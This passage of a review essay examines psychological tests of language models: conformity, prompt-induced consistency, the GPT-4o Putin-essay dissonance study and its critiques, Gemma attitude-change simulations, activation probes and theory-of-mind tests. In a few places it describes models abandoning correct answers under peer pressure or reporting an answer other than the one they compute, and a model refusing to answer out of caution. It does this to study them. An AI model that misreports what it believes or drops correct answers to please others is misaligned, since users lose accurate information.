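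The raw sizes of different effects provide little evidence about constructs. Huang and colleagues found the same order in all three of their models, with response biases largest, followed by information-processing, judgement and social biases. They suggest that this order reflects the models' architecture. However, the response score of 77–79% is a share of answers, while the judgement score is a shift of 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points. Almost any model could show the same order when the scores are on such different scales.

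### Consistency that the prompt creates

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, report much more favourable results. They gave four models that are now old (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Llama 3) 13 statements about Amazon's product recommendations. The statements covered how useful and easy to use the recommendations were, and whether the respondent intended to keep buying from Amazon. They concluded that the answers generally met the criteria for convergent, discriminant, predictive and external validity, although Llama 2 failed the convergent test.

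The way they collected the answers weakens this conclusion. Raising the temperature had produced too little variety for statistical tests, so they started each of a model's 500 runs with a random statement and a random rating. The model then rated the other statements in random order, with all the earlier ratings in the prompt.

Suppose the random start gives a rating of 2 to "Product recommendations make my shopping experience more enjoyable". A model that continues the text sensibly will also give a low rating to the same statement with "more interesting" in place of "more enjoyable". If the start is a 6 in another run, both ratings will be high. The two items then correlate strongly across runs, although the model may have no stable opinion of product recommendations. GPT-4o's internal consistency ranged from 0.91 to 0.96 on the three scales, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 for the 248 people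 who took the same survey. Lin's review warns more generally that pressure to stay coherent with earlier replies can make a model look consistent even if it doesn't have the trait.

Presenting each statement in a fresh conversation would stop earlier ratings from influencing later ones. If a model's answers then barely varied, internal consistency would be meaningless for that model, as it was for Claude, which gave identical ratings in Vitali and Banaji's study.

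The evidence for external validity is also thin. Li and colleagues compared how strongly usefulness and ease of use predicted the intention to buy in people and in four language models. Ease of use had a much larger coefficient than usefulness in people (0.65 against 0.22), but usefulness had the larger coefficient in all four models (0.46 against 0.30 in GPT-4o, for example). The researchers counted these results as agreement between people and models because every coefficient was positive and statistically significant.

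### Predicting behaviour outside the test

Li and colleagues use "predictive validity" to mean the share of variation in one part of the questionnaire that the other two parts explain, which was 44.3% for GPT-4o. A test of behaviour would instead have the model shop, which matters because models' descriptions of themselves often don't match what they do. For example, Lin's review cites a model that scored low on an extraversion questionnaire and then wrote highly extraverted replies to open-ended scenarios.

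It also describes simulations of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter orders the participant to give another person stronger and stronger electric shocks. Models prompted to be highly agreeable stopped obeying much earlier than models with no personality prompt. A researcher who took agreeableness as a measure of compliance would have predicted the opposite.

Indirect measures have sometimes been better predictors. One test in the review scored models' positive or negative associations with 5,000 neutral words, and the scores correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text the models later wrote. But the test and the outcome both concerned the tone of language, so this was easier than predicting behaviour in a group discussion from a quiz.

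A recommendation task is closer to ordinary use. *Incumbent Advantage* expressed the effect of each cue as an equivalent improvement in the product's rating or price. A moderate authority cue had the same effect as raising the rating by about 0.17 points or lowering the price by 15.3%. The corresponding values for social proof were 0.08 points and 7.4%. These units show how much a cue matters in practice, but not whether a separate conformity test would have predicted which models were most affected.

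None of these studies correlates a laboratory score for surprise, conformity or emphasis with the same models' behaviour in a multi-agent or retrieval task. To test this for conformity, a researcher could measure each model's source increment on quiz questions, then have the models solve different problems in live groups and record how often each abandons a correct answer after another member disagrees. For emphasis, the researcher could score models on the capitals test, then give them retrieved documents in which a false claim appears either as a heading or in the body text. The researcher would then measure how much more often each model repeats the claim when it is a heading.

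The score also has to predict better than simpler measures, such as the model's size, its accuracy when answering alone and its no-source rate. Suppose the no-source rate alone explains 36% of the variation in how often models abandon correct answers in live groups, and adding the source increment raises this to 38%. The increment would then add little to what a general tendency to follow text already predicts. If adding it raised the figure to 55%, and the improvement also appeared in model families that the researcher had not used to develop the test, the separate score for social influence would be worth measuring.

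## What a result says about the model

Even if a conformity score is reliable, agrees with other measures and predicts how a model behaves in live groups, researchers can still disagree about whether the model "conforms". They may disagree about the facts, or only about how much the word implies.

### Four claims and the evidence they need

A construct name can stand for claims of very different strength. In this table, each claim is stronger than the one above it.

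| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern occurs | The model switches to B more often after six peers choose B | A matched control, enough separate questions and an interval around the difference |
| It is a stable disposition | The model tends to follow groups | The same effect across wordings, tasks and occasions, and success in predicting behaviour elsewhere |
| It has the same causes as in people | The model follows groups for the reasons people do | The effect grows, shrinks and disappears under the same changes as in people, and rival explanations fail |
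| The model has the psychological state | The model wants the group's approval | An account of what the state consists of, and evidence that the model has it and that it produces the behaviour |

Lin likewise argues that more ambitious claims need more evidence, and gives an example of a pattern that was not a disposition. GPT models' answers to moral dilemmas seemed to favour saving more lives and saving humans over animals. When other researchers changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of these preferences reversed.

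Claims about a model's states, such as anxiety, also require evidence that the model can have those states. Lin draws on a causal theory of validity, in which a test measures an attribute only if the test-taker has the attribute and changes in it cause changes in the score. A model can agree with the statement "I worry about the future", but human anxiety presupposes a persistent self and an experience of time, and nobody has established that language models have either.

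### What the borrowed words commit researchers to

Many researchers use psychological terms only as labels. "Conformity" is shorter than "a rise in how often the model picks an answer after others have given it", and it points readers to decades of experiments with useful controls. This use is harmless if a reader can state the whole finding without the psychological term.

The words often keep their ordinary meaning despite the disclaimer. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), a philosophical analysis, describes how authors keep the force of psychological terms while hedging what they imply. One of its examples is a well-known paper that puts "reasoning" in scare quotes in its text but not in its title, which says that a prompting method "elicits reasoning". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such shorthand can promote unfounded assumptions about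 a system's mentality.

Machine psychology is more ambitious than labelling, but it does not require a model to have a mind. Its premise is that behavioural experiments can reveal regularities in a system, whatever it is made of. Hagendorff and colleagues point out that users deal with a model's behaviour and not its weights, that this behaviour is often too complex to predict from what researchers know about the weights, and that outsiders can run experiments on closed models. They also expect the regularities to predict how a model will handle new tasks and where it will fail.

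This is a good basis for claims about patterns and dispositions, although the dispositions may not last. Hagendorff and colleagues report that by 2024, many human-like biases found in one generation of models had largely disappeared in the next. The tests may have become too easy, or the models may have seen them in training. A finding is therefore established only for the model version tested until someone repeats it on the next one.

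Other researchers see deeper similarities. Tremblay (2026), in *Shared Minds*, a review of cognitive science and AI research, argues that human and artificial cognition seem to work through comparable mechanisms, since both rely on statistical processing, associative pattern recognition and approximation. If so, a human-like response from a model is unsurprising and may well have a human-like cause. But spam filters also rely on statistical processing, so this similarity is too general to show that a particular response, such as following a group, has the same cause in people and models.

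Critics object that the vocabulary brings in untested assumptions. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that anthropomorphic terms were common and becoming more so. They examine five assumptions behind the terms, including that models must reason in natural language and that researchers should evaluate models on benchmarks meant for people. They accept that these assumptions are often useful, but argue that relying on them narrows what researchers try.

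Conformity research supports their point. A researcher who calls the behaviour conformity might vary the size of the group or the status of its members, as psychologists did with people, but might not think to remove the group altogether. When Hu and Qu removed it, models abandoned almost as many correct answers as they had with six named peers.

In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, Van Rooij and Guest argue more broadly that AI systems are neither minds nor theories of how minds work. They compare these systems to tide tables. People could predict the tides long before they could explain them by the moon's gravity, and a tide table still doesn't explain them. Similarly, a model can reproduce human answers without explaining why people give them.

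Part of their case rests on a mathematical argument that machine learning cannot reach human-level cognition with any feasible amount of computing. The comparison with tide tables holds whether or not one accepts that argument, but the comparison is aimed mainly at researchers who use models to learn about people. A language model, like a tide table, is still a real object with measurable properties.

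### GPT-4o and the essays about Putin

A 2025 study of GPT-4o in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) shows why these disagreements matter. It concerns cognitive dissonance, the theory that people feel discomfort when their thoughts and actions conflict and reduce it by changing one of them. In Harvard University's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025), the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji gives the example of smokers who learn that smoking is dangerous. Instead of quitting, they are likely to question the evidence or think of a 90-year-old grandmother who chain-smokes.

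Psychologists often study dissonance by asking people to write an essay against their own opinion. Many writers then move toward the position they argued, mainly when they believe they chose to write the essay. If someone ordered them to write it, they can attribute the essay to the order, and their opinion changes little.

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran, Banaji and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a version of this task. The model wrote a positive essay about Vladimir Putin, a negative one, or a control essay about the normal distribution, with 50 conversations for each. The researchers then told it to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge to rate Putin on four seven-point questions. Ratings averaged 1.04 standard deviations above the overall mean after positive essays and 1.03 below it after negative ones.

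The researchers recognised that praise in a conversation might simply make later text more favourable. They therefore ran 900 more conversations in which they also varied choice. Some prompts told GPT-4o that it could freely choose which essay to write, but that one kind would be more useful. Others demanded one kind outright. The January 2025 preprint gives these average ratings, in standard deviations:

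| Essay | No choice | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Control | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Negative | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Positive minus negative | 1.76 | 2.32 |

Choice widened the gap by about a third. Better essays did not explain the increase. Claude 3.5 rated all 600 essays about Putin for quality and positivity, and the effect of choice barely changed when the researchers adjusted for these ratings.

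Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has developed "some functional analog to the human sense of self". They argue that choice matters in people because it makes an action one's own, and that since choice also mattered in GPT-4o, something in the model must function as a self. They don't claim that the model is conscious or feels dissonance, and they think mimicry is the most likely explanation.

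The results only partly match the human pattern. About three quarters of the gap (1.76 of 2.32) appeared even when GPT-4o had no choice, whereas people who are ordered to write an essay usually change their attitudes little. Most of GPT-4o's shift therefore does not fit dissonance, and the argument for a self depends on the remaining quarter.

That quarter could also have a simpler explanation. A model trained on human writing may have learned that people who volunteer to praise a politician usually like him, while people ordered to praise him may not. It could then rate the politician more favourably after a voluntary essay without referring to itself. A researcher could test this by telling the model that another writer had produced the essay, either freely or under orders. If choice still increased the shift in the model's own ratings, the effect would not require a self. If choice mattered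 only when the model was the author, the researchers' interpretation would be more plausible.

Even the phrase "attitude change" implies a lasting change, which the study did not show. People usually keep an attitude after they leave the laboratory. GPT-4o's ratings shifted within one conversation, and the researchers had switched off the memory feature that could carry information into the next. The theoretical language also became stronger between versions. The preprint's title refers to "cognitive consistency", while Lehr and colleagues' PNAS title refers to "cognitive dissonance", which is only one of several theories of the effect.

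Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first experiment in three formats and varied who wrote the essay. GPT-4o's ratings moved toward the essay's position whether it had written the essay or the user had supplied it. The basic shift therefore doesn't require the model to have acted against its views. But Cummins and colleagues did not vary how much choice the model had, so their experiments do not test the result behind the claim about selfhood.

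They also argue that every effect in a language model works through the context window, the text the model can draw on as it writes. A "context window effect" is therefore not an alternative explanation to selfhood, which would also work through that text. They suggest that the effect of choice could be one more arbitrary sensitivity to wording. Running the second experiment with several versions of the choice and of the order would show whether it is.

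Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) say in *Reply to Cummins et al* that they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance. They reject the charge of anthropomorphism and present new data that they say invalidate their critics' evidence.

The basic pattern is well supported, since a second team reproduced the effect of the essays. Showing that the model has a stable disposition would require more evidence than results for one politician and one model, which is now old. The evidence that the shift has the same causes as in people is mixed, because choice increases the shift, as it does in people, but the shift also occurs without it.

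### Different procedures that produce the same behaviour

Even a closer match with human behaviour would not have shown that GPT-4o's ratings changed because of dissonance, because psychologists have other explanations for the same human results. Elliot Aronson's self-consistency theory limits the relevant conflicts to those that threaten people's view of themselves as moral or competent. In Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people infer what they think from what they have done, without any conflict.

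Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, turned all three theories into procedures for Gemma 3, a language model from Google, which played characters taking part in classic experiments. Each procedure adds reasoning steps before the character acts:

- **Dissonance.** The model lists the character's attitudes and beliefs, looks for contradictions with the character's behaviour, and picks a way to resolve any that matter.
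- **Self-consistency.** The model does the same, but counts only contradictions that threaten the character's self-image.
- **Self-perception.** The model asks what kind of person the character is, what kind of situation this is, and what such a person would do in it.

In one experiment, the character spends half an hour turning pegs, then agrees to tell the next participant that the task was enjoyable, for either $5 or $200. In the original 1959 study, which paid $1 or $20, people who were paid less rated the task as more enjoyable. In another experiment, the character waits ten minutes, expecting to have to eat a dead earthworm. The experimenter then offers to let the character measure the worm instead. In the original study, 80% of people in this position still ate it.

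The table gives enjoyment on a scale from −5 to 5. Each result for Gemma comes from 50 simulations.

| Participant | Enjoyment, low pay | Enjoyment, high pay | Ate the worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, original studies | 1.35 | −0.05 | 80% |
| Gemma with dissonance | 0.92 | 0.09 | 60% |
| Gemma with self-consistency | 0.77 | 0.39 | 78% |
| Gemma with self-perception | 1.03 | −0.07 | 4% |
| Gemma with no added procedure | 1.15 | 1.33 | 0% |

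All three procedures reproduced the higher enjoyment after low pay. Self-perception, which involves no conflict or discomfort, gave the closest match, so it would be wrong to conclude from those ratings alone that the character had resolved a dissonance. The ratings of Putin raise the same difficulty, because more than one theory predicts a larger effect when the essay is written by choice.

The worm experiment does separate the procedures, because self-perception requires an action to draw conclusions from and the character has not yet done anything with the worm. Behaviour can therefore help to identify a mechanism if the researcher chooses a situation in which the theories predict different behaviour.

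The match with people is also less impressive than it looks in the table, because Matyas and colleagues adjusted the simulations by hand until the three procedures produced the known effects. In early runs, some characters enjoyed the pegs as a form of meditation, so the researchers gave them a memory of finding the task tedious. Others agreed to help because the experimenter seemed stressed, so the researchers kept reminding them how large or small the payment was. In the dissonance procedure, the researchers even told the model that people usually rationalise completed actions rather than reverse them.

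Some mismatches remained after this tuning. When characters could choose freely from the start, about a fifth of those using the dissonance or self-consistency procedure ate the worm, although nobody did in the original study. In a third experiment, people came to like a product more after choosing it, especially if the choice was hard. With the self-perception procedure, the increase was 1.63 points after hard choices and 1.24 after easy ones. The difference of 0.39 has a standard error of about 0.26, so it could be due to chance.

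Matyas and colleagues claim that the procedures are enough to produce the human patterns, not that people use them. They contrast their work with Lehr and colleagues' GPT-4o study, because Gemma 3 showed the effects only when a procedure was added. This doesn't refute the earlier study, which tested a different model on a different task, but it suggests that learning from human text is not always enough to reproduce a human effect.

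### What evidence from inside a model could add

Researchers disagree about whether matching behaviour is ever enough to trust a model. Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, traces this to two views of opaque models. On one view, a model that reliably gives the right results can be trusted even if nobody knows how it works. On the other, researchers must also examine its processing, because a flawed procedure can give correct results. The simulations with Gemma support the second view for claims about causes.

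If a model answers A when alone and B after six peers choose B, the peers may have changed which answer the model computes as correct, or only the answer it reports. Asch's subjects described both experiences. A researcher could distinguish the two in a model by training a probe on its internal activations to identify the correct option on questions it answers alone, then applying the probe to questions where the model has switched. If the probe still identifies A as correct, the peers probably changed only the reported answer.

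A probe may also detect information that plays no part in the answer. For example, Dillitzer and colleagues found that capitals attracted a model's attention without reliably changing its accuracy. The researcher therefore has to alter the activations that the probe relies on and check whether this changes the answer when a random alteration of the same size does not.

The same method could test the dissonance explanation. If GPT-4o's extra shift came from a conflict between the essay and the model's usual view, a researcher with access to the model's activations should be able to find a trace of that conflict. Removing the trace should eliminate the effect of choice but leave the rest of the essay's effect.

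Bito and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B's activations under a named ballot with its activations when peers were better informed. This comparison needs a similar follow-up. To get evidence that the named ballot acts through its own mechanism, researchers would need to alter the activations associated with it and show that the model then responds less to the ballot but just as much to better-informed peers.

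Internal evidence also depends on the controls used to collect it. A researcher might compare activations with and without six wrong peers and call the difference a "conformity direction". That difference could equally represent the same letter appearing six times. Internal tests therefore need Hu and Qu's condition with no speaker as much as behavioural tests do.

A correlation between a model's activations and recordings from human brains would not show that the two work alike. Van Rooij and Guest give the example of a digital clock and an analogue one, whose parts correlate because both keep time, even though the clocks work in fundamentally different ways. Even a complete account of why a model switched to B would not show whether the model feels anything when it disagrees with a group.

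### Rejecting a construct too quickly

The two clocks also show why a difference in mechanism is not enough to reject a construct. A digital clock tells the time without gears. Similarly, if conformity means changing an answer because others have given a different one, a system can conform without a human brain. The objection that a model only predicts the next token is no stronger than the objection, in a study of people, that a brain is only neurons firing.

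Lin recommends developing computational analogs of psychological constructs, which keep a construct's role in a theory but allow for a different mechanism. The update ratio works this way, because it applies to anything whose beliefs a researcher can measure before and after evidence. Dissonance is harder to adapt. A shift in ratings can't establish dissonance if its definition includes discomfort, but a language model could have it if the word refers only to a tendency to bring opinions into line with chosen actions. Researchers should say which definition they mean, since Lehr and colleagues and their critics seem partly to be arguing about different ones.

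A model may also fail a test because the test requires a skill other than the one it is meant to measure. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* covers theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and intend. GPT-4 scored higher than people on tests of irony, hinting and strange stories, but failed a test about faux pas. Llama 2 70B did better than people on the faux pas test, though it was otherwise the weakest of the three models in the study.

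To recognise a faux pas, the reader has to see that one character feels hurt and that the speaker did not know something. A cautious model might follow the story and still refuse to say what the speaker knew, because the text never states it. A model that always answers "the speaker didn't know" would pass without following the story. The researchers therefore wrote new versions of the test to find out why the models had succeeded or failed.

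Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, offer a better basis for a negative conclusion. They test whether a model has a coherent and consistent account of how mental states cause behaviour, one that applies across domains but need not match the human account. GPT-4o could have passed by reasoning about minds in an unfamiliar way, so its failure is stronger evidence that it lacks a theory of mind than a low score on a test that only compares its answers with people's.
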